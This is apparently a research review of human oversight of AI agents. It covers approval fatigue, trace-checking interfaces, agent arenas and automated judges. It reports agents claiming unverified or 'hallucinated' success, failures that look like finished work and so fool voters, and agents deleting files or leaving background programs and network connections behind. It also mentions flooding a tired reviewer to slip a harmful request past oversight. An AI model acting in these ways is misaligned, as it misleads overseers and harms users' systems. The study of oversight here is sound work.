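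Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is reasonable, and it shows that automatic approval doesn't have to mean nobody is watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical account, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

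The rise from 5% to 9% may overstate how much more closely experienced users supervise. A turn can contain one action or hundreds. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn offers more opportunities to interrupt, and the number of interruptions per action could be flat or falling. Beginners also intervene when they refuse an action the agent asks them to approve, but these refusals may not count as interruptions. And people who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

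Neither rate shows whether people caught the agent's mistakes. A programmer who interrupts may have spotted a bug or changed her mind about what she wanted. She can also often restore an earlier version of a file, so it makes sense to let the agent work and correct it later. Someone whose agent is sending messages or buying tickets can't rely on being able to undo its actions.

### When requests become routine

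In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. According to the Polish science news site Kopalnia Wiedzy, they warn that people are less vigilant about later requests than the first ones, especially once the agent has worked well for a while. Users are also judging a process they didn't carry out, and they may take fluent language as a sign that the work is correct.

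Research on security warnings supports the concern that people will approve repeated requests without reading them. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. There is less direct evidence about agents. Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience, but choosing to turn requests off is different from approving them without reading them.

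If a reviewer's attention does run out, extra requests can cause harm as well as annoyance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding her with harmless requests before the harmful one arrives. Each extra request gives her another chance to stop a problem, but may make her less likely to catch problems in the other requests.

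This is a good argument against asking about every click, but a much weaker one against asking before a payment, where a mistake is costly and a later check may come too late. Payments are also rarer than clicks, so asking about them takes less of the user's attention. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also recommends that designers decide explicitly how to supervise money transfers, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to other people. If the software around the model enforces a fixed rule to ask before these actions, the agent doesn't have to notice that something is wrong before it asks.

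Dangerous actions can look routine. An agent booking a hotel might click on the wrong Springfield, for example, and the mistake becomes expensive only when the agent pays for the room. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set controls in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it and review its work afterwards, rather than relying on a single moment of approval.

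Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose slowing people down by asking them to state their reasons before approving, for important decisions only. Someone who has to write why a booking is right may notice that she doesn't know which town it is in. But after many bookings, she may start typing "looks fine" every time. Even if she takes the question seriously, she will often have to look back at what the agent did before she can answer.

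## Checking finished work from the agent's record

A user who wasn't watching can still check an agent's work afterwards by reading the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran three studies of how well people do this with Magentic-UI. The first looked at how people used the standard trace, the second tried three ways of summarising it, and the third tested a new interface based on the most successful summary.

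### The price of a child's ticket

In one task of the first study, the agent had to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. The answer is the cost of day tickets for four visits minus the price of the passes, so a $5 error in the price of one child's ticket changes the result by $20.

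Participants completed the task twelve times and got the wrong answer ten times. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to find the correct answer.

The aquarium also has separate prices for residents of Washington State, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because she happened to be watching. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to apply them.

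The other two tasks went better. Adding a pizza to an online basket failed in one of nine completed attempts. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant read it and believed it, but the basket held only two. The third task was to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe website, and five of ten results were wrong. The agent usually hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

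Many participants started with the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked odd. An estimated ticket price doesn't look odd if it is plausible, so users have no reason to investigate it, as with the silent defects in the coding study. Even when participants noticed a warning sign, they didn't always check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Those who read the trace often found it repetitive, and nine of the twelve complained about the amount of text or the number of screenshots.

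### Three ways to shorten the record

In the second study, participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and were now returning to a finished result. They saw one of three summaries, with the full trace still available beside it:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes show the agent's main actions and arrows show their order. A frame surrounds repeated work, such as looking up reviews for six different hikes.
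- **Citation.** A short text justifies the answer. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens the screenshots that support it.
- **Specification.** A checklist shows the requirements that a correct answer must meet and whether the agent met them. Below it is a list of assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes doesn't want to bring guests.

Participants could judge an answer correct or incorrect, or say that they had insufficient information to confirm it.

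| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. The gap of 26 percentage points between the flowchart and the specification could be due to chance, because its margin of error would be about 28 points even if the tasks had been equally hard.

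The tasks also differed between designs. With the flowchart, one of the two wrong answers was a link to dog genome files, which someone without a biology background may find hard to judge. With the specification, one was a list of five gyms near a museum, only two of which belonged on the list. The scoring differed too, since "insufficient information" counted as right for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Someone who gave that verdict every time would have scored 100% on the wrong answers with citations and 50% on those with the flowchart or specification.

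The specification may have done best partly because it was less convenient. Participants took the longest with it and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations. One said the context was "very torn apart". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether this distance from the process makes people think harder.

Participants did not consistently prefer one design. On average, they ranked the specification first and the original trace last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the original trace came first because it had the most detail, and the flowchart came last.

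### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants accepted a wrong answer in the second study, six of the twelve explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

For one question, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A sensible agent would search a review website, check the ratings and read the reviews. That description fits both a run that gets the right answer and one that overlooks whether the reviewers had children. The plan was sound in outline, but a participant who caught an error noticed that the agent's decisions didn't include checking the individual reviews for a mention of a child.

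How much a reasonable process should reassure someone depends on how often wrong runs look reasonable too. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reasonable})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reasonable})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 85% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. A reader who feels much more certain than that is giving the process too much weight. These numbers are invented, but the 85% is plausible because a language model can write a sensible account of nearly any run.

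The process can still be useful, since participants also found errors by comparing the agent's route with the one they would have taken. A flowchart of the main steps should expose a missing step more easily than a careless reading of one review, which may explain why participants did poorly with it.

Evidence can persuade people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion he could think of. Others opened only some of the screenshots behind a claim but believed they had checked thoroughly.

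Studies of explanations in other settings have found similar effects. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. People judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. With a full reasoning trace, they judged 64.5% of answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. False trust was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who agreed found fewer flaws in its reasoning. This is a correlation, and spotting a flaw may also lead people to stop agreeing. But it fits the aquarium task, where participants tended to look at the trace only if the answer surprised them.

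### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace, so that participants could see the requirements without losing the context. Each requirement has a green tick if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if that is unclear, or a red cross if the evidence contradicts it. The assumptions come next, each with a short explanation. Clicking an icon beside an item scrolls to the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important part highlighted, and another link opens the website itself.

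One task was to find particular files of the dog genome. The agent had several breeds to choose from and took the most common one. A participant said she would have had to read a lot to discover this with the standard trace, but the new interface listed it as an assumption.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers using the standard trace and four using the new interface. The table shows the main results, with effect sizes as Hedges' $g$.

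| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 232.9 s | 221.3 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when catching an error | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

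The researchers present faster error-finding as a benefit of the interface, but the interval for that effect includes zero. Confidence in missed errors is the only measure whose interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

### No more errors caught

The paper reports one accuracy figure for right and wrong answers combined. It doesn't state how many errors people caught, but the counts can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

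Participants made 48 judgements with each display, 24 of them about wrong answers. With the new interface, 77.1% of the judgements were right, or 37 of 48. The results contain no case of a participant rejecting a correct answer with the new interface, so 24 of those 37 were correct answers that participants accepted, and the other 13 must be errors they caught.

With the standard trace, 72.9% means 35 right judgements. For correct answers that participants rejected, the average confidence was 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is what two ratings of 1 and 2 would give. Two false rejections leave 22 correct answers accepted and, again, 13 errors caught. The published averages confirm this, since weighting each group's confidence by its count gives the overall figure:

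$$\frac{13 \times 3.54 + 11 \times 3.64 + 2 \times 1.50 + 22 \times 5.05}{48} \approx 4.17.$$

The same check works for the times and for the new interface.

| Reconstructed by arithmetic | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All right judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

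Participants caught 54% of the errors with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The sample is too small to show that the new interface has no effect on catching errors, and the 24 judgements covered only four different wrong answers.

Meanwhile, participants became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence rose from 3.64 with the standard trace (between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident) to 4.82 with the new interface (nearly "quite confident"). With 11 missed errors per display and several measures to compare, this increase could be due to chance. But the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also disappeared. When participants accepted a right answer, their confidence averaged 5.05 with the standard trace and 4.71 with the new interface. Someone using the standard trace could therefore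 have caught some mistakes by rechecking the answers she felt least sure about, but this wouldn't have helped with the new interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that participants were misled by the green ticks, which also appeared beside requirements that the agent only claimed to have met. One participant complained that the tick looked "100% confident". Participants also focused on what was easy to verify. Nine of the twelve often checked calculations, and several checked whether a screenshot matched the text, but they could do both and still miss an error elsewhere.

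### What the agent didn't look for

A trace records what the agent did, but some errors are omissions. In the tuna recipe example, every recipe listed may be genuine and every screenshot accurate, yet the user can't tell from them that the agent never reached the appetizer section.

One question in the third study asked for the highest-rated film with the actress Isabelle Adjani under two hours long and available on a certain streaming service. The agent answered that no film met the criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To reject this answer with good reason, a participant had to find a film that the agent had missed or wrongly ruled out. One participant described the general problem: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." He had to trust that the search was complete.

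Citations can make this worse by steering the reader towards the sources the agent used. A participant in the second study objected that citations made people think "in the same way" as the agent, when the web has many other sources. The man who accepted the agent's bin bags had a similar problem. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task.

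The specification partly solves this. A yellow question mark shows that the agent looked for something but didn't find it, and a list of assumptions shows where the agent could have chosen differently. One participant preferred the specification because the other two summaries looked confident even when the agent had failed to find information. But the list can include only the assumptions that someone has identified. Two participants were suspicious when it was short or empty, since the agent had probably made choices that the list left out.

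Some omissions do leave evidence in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A person reading the record could in principle catch these errors, but would have to find the contradiction among all the other steps. For the other 28% of failed runs, she may need to look outside the record.

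### When the standard of correctness changes

Participants and the researchers sometimes disagreed about how to calculate an answer, not about the facts. For example, the aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to calculate the savings differently, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. All three methods are reasonable, but they give different results.

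The agent's own assumptions varied too. It treated the family as out-of-state visitors at the aquarium, but as Washington residents in a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum. The aquarium's website shows resident prices only after the user ticks a box, while the museum lists all its prices on one page. The website's layout seems to have determined which assumption the agent made. The researchers found that test questions with more than one reasonable answer also tended to be based on whichever assumption took the least effort.

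This makes some verdicts hard to score. The benchmark's answer to the museum question is $61, the same as the agent's. A participant who imagined a family from Oregon would have had a good reason to reject that answer, but the study would have counted the rejection as a false alarm.

People also change their minds after seeing a result. In the first study, some participants added dishes to their order once they saw the menu, and others asked for the results in a new format. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and said this was "probably good enough". Unlike the participants who didn't notice the estimated ticket price, she knew what was missing and decided she didn't need it, so it would be harsh to call this a failure of oversight.

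Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people will still need to review the work of better agents, because an agent can't know every preference in advance. This is convincing, but it also means that a checklist of requirements written before the run may no longer describe what the user wants at the end. Participants asked for a way to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent adjust its work, which the test version didn't support.

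### The case for the checklist

The researchers defend their design mainly by arguing that people need detail to find errors, but a full list of actions is too long to read. A summary of the steps is shorter, but it hides the detail people need to spot the errors. Their design therefore keeps the whole trace and uses the requirements to guide people to the parts that matter. Half of the participants said they had relied heavily on the requirements, and several praised the links. Compared with participants in the second study, they also less often cited a reasonable process as grounds for accepting a wrong answer.

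The researchers' explanation for why accuracy did not improve is that many participants did the task themselves on the web, so they may have found the same errors with either display. They suggest the interface could matter more at home, where people would make less effort. But the extra confidence could also do more harm there, since fewer people would check the answer independently.

It is also unclear who would write the checklist outside a study. The researchers propose that other AI models could do it, with one predicting the requirements and another judging whether the agent had met them. However, plausible explanations can mislead models too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), such explanations made 14 AI judges more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. The rejection rate fell by about 11 percentage points on average for correct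 answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones, so more mistakes got through. Text that looked like an explanation but said nothing specific didn't have this effect, so the content seems to have persuaded the judges.

A judge that reads only the agent's account could mark a false claim as true. Checking the website or file directly would be safer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that independent judges and repeated checks of the environment were the two kinds of control that could address most of the failures it studied.

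### Opening the page instead of reading about it

Users can also check the work themselves if the interface makes it easy. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first looked at how much of a trace people need. Across 96 agent runs, the average run had about 12 steps, of which only three contained evidence for the final answer. The HANSEL tool uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages and opens them as live websites, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location and immediately see the correct results.

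Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and submitted what they believed was the right answer. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and had the agent's answer with links to its sources for the other half. The step-by-step trace was available throughout. Participants who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it, and they found the work easier with HANSEL.

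Participants submitted 46 right answers out of 56 with HANSEL and 42 out of 56 without it. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the study gives much better evidence that HANSEL makes checking faster than that it makes checking more accurate. These totals also combine cases where the agent was right with cases where it was wrong. The study also used the museum question, but its version states that the family lives in Washington, which removes the ambiguity about resident prices.

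HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, so it missed about one in seven. But the pages are live, so a user can scroll further or search again to look beyond what the agent saw.

A graph of the agent's work has also helped people find errors, despite the poor results of the flowchart in the Microsoft study. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Trace2Flow to turn finished runs into editable workflow graphs. Users can open each step to see its input and output, and run it again. The 20 participants understood the runs better and detected more errors with the graph than with only the chat and a progress checklist. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the instructions, the graph and the output.

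The errors may have been the kind that a graph shows well. In one task, the instructions mixed up two groups of news articles, so the relevant ones went to a spreadsheet and the irrelevant ones to a team's chat channel. In another, the agent added all customer reviews to a spreadsheet instead of only the new ones. A reader can see such mistakes by following where the data goes, but the flowchart in the Microsoft study showed only the main actions. The comparison was also less demanding than in the Microsoft study, where participants always had the full trace.

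Wu and colleagues included an error in every run, so the study can't show whether the graph also made people reject good work.

### What changed on the computer

An agent can give the right answer and still leave unwanted changes behind. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about agents such as OpenClaw, which can install software and change settings. Many knew these agents were risky but couldn't say what an agent might have changed or whether uninstalling it would undo the changes. One said, "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed."

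Their prototype, AgentTrace, organises the record of a run into five views:

- **Timeline:** what the agent did, in order.
- **Resources:** the files, websites, passwords and other things it used or changed.
- **Permissions:** which tool and account it used for each action, and whether the user had approved it.
- **Provenance:** what led to each action, such as the user's request or text on a web page.
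- **Lasting changes:** what remains after the task, such as new programs, altered settings or a process still running.

Twelve other people then reviewed three invented scenarios. In one, the agent completed its task but also opened a network connection point and left a program running in the background. Participants reviewed the scenarios with AgentTrace and with a chat-style summary plus a simplified log.

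| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Planted risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the plan for cleaning up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Perceived understanding, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Confidence in judging safety, from 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The study measured whether people detected risky actions and whether they felt they understood what had happened. With the summary, participants tended to notice obvious actions such as installing a package, but missed changed settings and programs left running. With AgentTrace, they found more of these and made more specific plans for cleaning up, such as naming the settings file to restore instead of only saying they would uninstall the agent.

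The comparison gave AgentTrace an advantage, however. Several questions were about lasting changes, which AgentTrace shows in a separate view, and it can also highlight potentially risky actions. The researchers do not report how often participants marked safe actions as risky, so someone who marked every action as risky could have received full credit for detection. They also claim that the interface supports better calibrated trust, but they measured this with participants' own ratings and did not compare participants' trust with how safe the runs were.

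The statistics also need checking, because two of the reported p-values don't match their test statistics. For the factual questions, the paper reports a p-value of 0.003, but the test statistic with twelve pairs of scores corresponds to about 0.01, which would still be significant. For the calibrated trust rating, it reports 0.008, but the test statistic corresponds to roughly 0.06, which would not be significant. The results section also contains a leftover drafting note, which suggests that nobody checked the manuscript carefully.

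AgentTrace was a mock-up with a complete record of each invented run. A working version would need software that records changes to files, settings and running programs without relying on the agent's account. Otherwise, the list of lasting changes could leave out whatever the agent's summary leaves out.

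## Comparing agents and scoring their runs

A person can judge which of two attempts at the same task is better, instead of checking one agent's work. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 agents this way. Its website is modeled on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote which.

### Two desktops and one vote

The user picks Windows or Ubuntu (a version of Linux) and sets up the desktop, for instance by uploading a file or opening a website. She then types a task of her own, such as sending her CV to a jobs channel on Slack. Two agents, known to her only as A and B, carry it out at the same time on identical cloud computers. Each can take up to 50 steps and can pause to ask her a question.

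The website replays both runs side by side and marks where each agent clicked or typed. On one form, the user votes for A, B or a tie, and rates each agent's work as correct, partially correct or wrong. She learns the agents' names only after completing the form.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, about half from unpaid visitors and half from paid Prolific participants. They kept 2,201 after removing duplicate tasks, requests that didn't need a computer (such as telling a joke), sessions with technical faults, and votes on agents that were right less than 10% of the time in their first 100 votes. They also removed tasks that needed an account, a payment or a change to the system, so the ranking leaves out many of the actions that people most want to approve themselves.

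### From votes to ratings

The researchers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. The chance that a user prefers agent A to agent B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}}.$$

They look for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, then convert them to the Elo scale used in chess:

$$E_m = 400 \log_{10}\left(e^{\beta_m}\right) + 1000.$$

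Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest rating, 1167, and Operator is fourth with 1064. Only the difference of 103 points matters for the prediction:

$$P(\text{Sonnet 4} \succ \text{Operator}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-103/400}} \approx 0.64.$$

About a third of all votes were ties, so this doesn't mean that 64 users in 100 would vote for Sonnet 4. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, and this pair ties as often as the others, about 48 users in 100 would vote for Sonnet 4, 19 for Operator, and 33 would call it a tie.

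The ratings also have a margin of error, which the researchers estimate by redrawing the votes at random 1,000 times and recalculating. They report that the intervals for Sonnet 4 and second-placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't overlap. That is hard to believe, because the two ratings are only 27 points apart and each agent took part in only 400 to 500 comparisons. By a rough calculation, each rating then has a margin of about 25 points or more in either direction. Users also marked the two agents' work correct almost equally often (52.0% and 52.3%), so it is safer to treat them as tied.

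### How the ranking differs from benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compare five agents and describe "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed benchmarks. The table shows the rankings. Sonnet 4 has no result on the two web tests, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.

| Agent | Arena rating | Arena rank | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
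| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1064 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

WebVoyager ranks Operator, UI-TARS and Claude 3.7 in the opposite order from the arena ratings, but on OSWorld only two adjacent agents switch places. The researchers' chart makes the difference from OSWorld look larger because it puts Operator above UI-TARS in the arena, contradicting the ratings.

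CoAct-1 is an agent that can write code as well as click. Its developers reported a 60.1% success rate on OSWorld, a record at the time, but arena users marked only 41.8% of its runs correct. It did well on technical tasks such as fixing code, while on everyday tasks it often used a coding tool when clicking would have worked better. Its fifth place is uncertain because it received only 110 votes, but these results fit the kind of work users brought. Their requests averaged about 17 words and often had no single right answer, and only 20.7% of the 1,000 requests the researchers sorted resembled OSWorld tasks.

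A fixed benchmark such as OSWorld therefore measures something different from the arena. OSWorld's designers know what the final state of the machine should be, so the benchmark can check it. The arena accepts any task, but its only measure of the result is the user's opinion.

### What voters reward

Correctness mattered most, and agents whose work users more often marked correct also won more votes. Some of this link may be circular, because the same person gives both answers on one form, and someone who likes an agent's run may be readier to call it correct. Some of the correctness figures are also uncertain. UI-TARS has a correctness rate of 49.9% in the main ranking but 39.2% in a chart based on a different count.

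When users marked both agents correct, speed made little difference. The preferred agent took about one step and two seconds less on average.

Users also seemed to like agents that consulted them. A question makes sense when the request leaves something out, such as which file to use. Runs with one or two questions to the user had higher win rates than runs with none or many. But Sonnet 4 and Operator were among the agents that asked good questions, and Sonnet 4 may have won its votes for other reasons. Comparing runs by the same agent with and without a question would better show whether the questions made the difference.

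The evidence on self-correction has a similar weakness. The researchers counted steps in which an agent's reasoning contained words such as "mistake" or "retry". Agents with more of these steps won more votes, but their work was also more often correct. Agents that kept repeating nearly identical actions won fewer votes and were less often correct.

Users can prefer one agent's run to another's even when neither finishes the task. In one case, a user asked for every "challenges" in a document to be replaced with "difficulties" in red. OpenAI's o3 kept reopening the same formatting window. OpenAI's computer-use model tried one shade after another but eventually typed in the numbers for pure red. The user marked both runs as partially correct and preferred the computer-use model's.

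It is reasonable for voters to prefer agents that show effort, but visible effort doesn't reliably indicate success. In the runs Kumar and colleagues studied, agents' remarks about going in circles were more common when the run failed, so a voter who takes such remarks as a sign of care may be rewarding an agent for struggling.

### When the voter misses an error

Users can't penalize an agent for errors they overlook, and this may distort the ranking. Suppose two agents each succeed at 60% of their tasks. Agent A visibly gets stuck when it fails, so voters always notice. Agent B's failures look like finished work, and voters notice only half of them. That is close to the share of errors that participants caught in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study.

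B then appears to succeed 80% of the time. If voters pick the agent that seems to have succeeded and call a tie when both or neither do, and the two agents fail independently, B wins 32% of the comparisons, A wins 12% and 56% are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, B scores 60% and is rated 70 points above A. Although the two agents are equally good, this gap is as large as the one between third and sixth place on the real leaderboard.

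An agent gains an advantage with users when its wrong result looks right, not simply when it works out of sight. CoAct-1 made tool errors that didn't appear in the replay, but users liked it less, probably because they could see that the task wasn't done.

Voters can also be generous about clearly visible failures. One user asked the agents to add a password to a PDF file and reopen it to prove that the password worked. Claude 3.7 did so, and the replay showed the password prompt. At its last published step, UI-TARS was still trying to type into an inactive password box, but the user marked its work as partially correct even though the file had no password.

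As one of several checks on the votes, Wang and colleagues had three people independently label 100 of the runs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha was 0.72 for preference, 0.78 for correctness, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.8 as the usual standard and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so these values are acceptable but not high. Agreement also doesn't rule out shared errors, because three people who watch the same convincing replay may all accept a wrong result.

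The researchers then altered some of the votes at random to see how far the ranking would change. With 10% of votes altered, the rank correlation with the original was 0.87, and with 30% it was 0.61. For 12 agents, these correlations correspond to about 4 and 13 of the 66 pairs changing order. But the errors users miss aren't random, because they favor the agent whose failures look most like successes. Collecting more votes wouldn't remove that bias. A better check would be to compare users' correctness labels with the final files and settings for a sample of tasks.

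### Scoring runs against criteria

In annotation, unlike voting, trained people score each recorded run by itself against written criteria, usually without having set the task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs of phone agents as successes or failures. They could watch the video, step through the screenshots and read the agent's reasoning. Two to four of them judged each run separately, then discussed any disagreement before settling on a label.

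This makes careless mistakes less likely than in a quick vote, and the scores don't depend on which other agent was running. But annotators have only the request, so they don't know what else the user wanted.

Two annotators in the phone study agreed 88.4% of the time on average. To turn this into Cohen's kappa, one needs the agreement expected by chance. If two people label independently, and each says "success" with probability $p$, the chance that they agree is

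$$p_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

In the final labels, 52.8% of the runs were successes. Taking that as each annotator's rate, $p_e$ is 0.50, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.884 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.77.$$

If 90% of the runs had been successes, two people labelling at random in that proportion would have agreed 82% of the time. The same 88.4% agreement would then give a kappa of only about 0.36. As agents improve, annotators will therefore agree more often by chance, and high agreement will be weaker evidence that they judge runs consistently.

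Annotation is slower when annotators judge the steps as well as the result. Under Dong's scheme, they record which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step makes progress towards it. A run can have hundreds of steps, so researchers understandably want a model to do this work.

### An automated judge and the base rate

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied agents' tendency to pursue a goal without considering whether it is safe, sensible or possible, which they call blind goal-directedness. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often choose by name without reading them and end up deleting all the files. In another, the user wants to protect confidential files with a setting that gives everyone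 access to them.

An automated judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini found the behaviour in 80.8% of runs, averaged over nine models. Its input was the agent's reasoning and actions, a text description of each screen, and a note on what might go wrong in that task. To test the judge, three of the researchers labelled 48 runs by an agent based on GPT-4.1 and took the majority verdict. The judge's label matched that verdict in 45 runs (93.75%).

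If the behaviour had been as common in this sample as in the main results, a judge that answered "yes" every time, without reading anything, would have agreed with people about 81% of the time. However, the published scores imply that it was less common. The judge found every run that people had labelled as blind, and 90.9% of its positive verdicts were right. Only one set of counts fits those figures and three disagreements:

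| | People: blind | People: not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: blind | 30 | 3 |
| Judge: not blind | 0 | 15 |

The judge did much better than one that always answered yes, which would have agreed on 30 of 48 runs (62.5%). Kappa calculated from these counts is about 0.86. Shayegani and colleagues report 0.819, but they give 0.862 for another version of the judge with the same agreement and error rates, so 0.819 is probably a mistake.

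All three disagreements involved contradictory or impossible requests. In one task, the user wants to crop a picture to a negative size. Some agents opened the program and loaded the picture before they detected the problem and stopped. People usually forgave this, whereas the judge required the agent to detect the problem earlier. A clearer written criterion for how early the agent must do so might settle the disagreement.

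If 9.1% of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong for every model, the headline average rate of blind behaviour would fall from 80.8% to about 73%. That error rate is too uncertain for a firm correction because it rests on three errors on one model's runs. The sample also wasn't typical, since the judge flagged 69% of it but 84% of the same model's runs in the main results. Even so, a rate of 73% would still support the researchers' main point.

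### How well newer judges do

Model judges are cheaper than human evaluators. The BLIND-ACT judge cost about $3.30 for 90 runs, or less than 4 cents per run, while Wang and colleagues paid Prolific participants $0.50 per evaluation. Whether a model judge is good enough depends on the information it is given and the kind of judgment it has to make.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge with a program that inspects the state of the software after the run. On 120 tasks, the program agreed with the human verdict 113 times, while the judge did so 95 times. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The judge also saw only part of the terminal window and had to infer the rest, which the program could check directly. People who watch a replay have the same limited view, so they may make some of the same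 errors.

Agreement was higher in *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences and ask for missing information. A model judge using written criteria agreed with people on whether the agent succeeded in 97 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. But only one person labelled each run, so the study could not measure how often two people would agree.

The choice of judge also matters. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the main judge agreed with each of four annotators at a kappa of at least 0.64. When five other models scored the same 128 runs, most of them agreed well with one another, but GPT-5.4 agreed less with the others.

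In *EVIDENT* (2026), annotators check both whether the agent completed the task and whether the run contains evidence for what the agent claims. One of their four labels is "hallucinated success". In 126 runs, people and model judges rarely disagreed about task completion, but they disagreed more often about the evidence, particularly when it was visual. High agreement on task completion is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can check an agent's claims about its own work.

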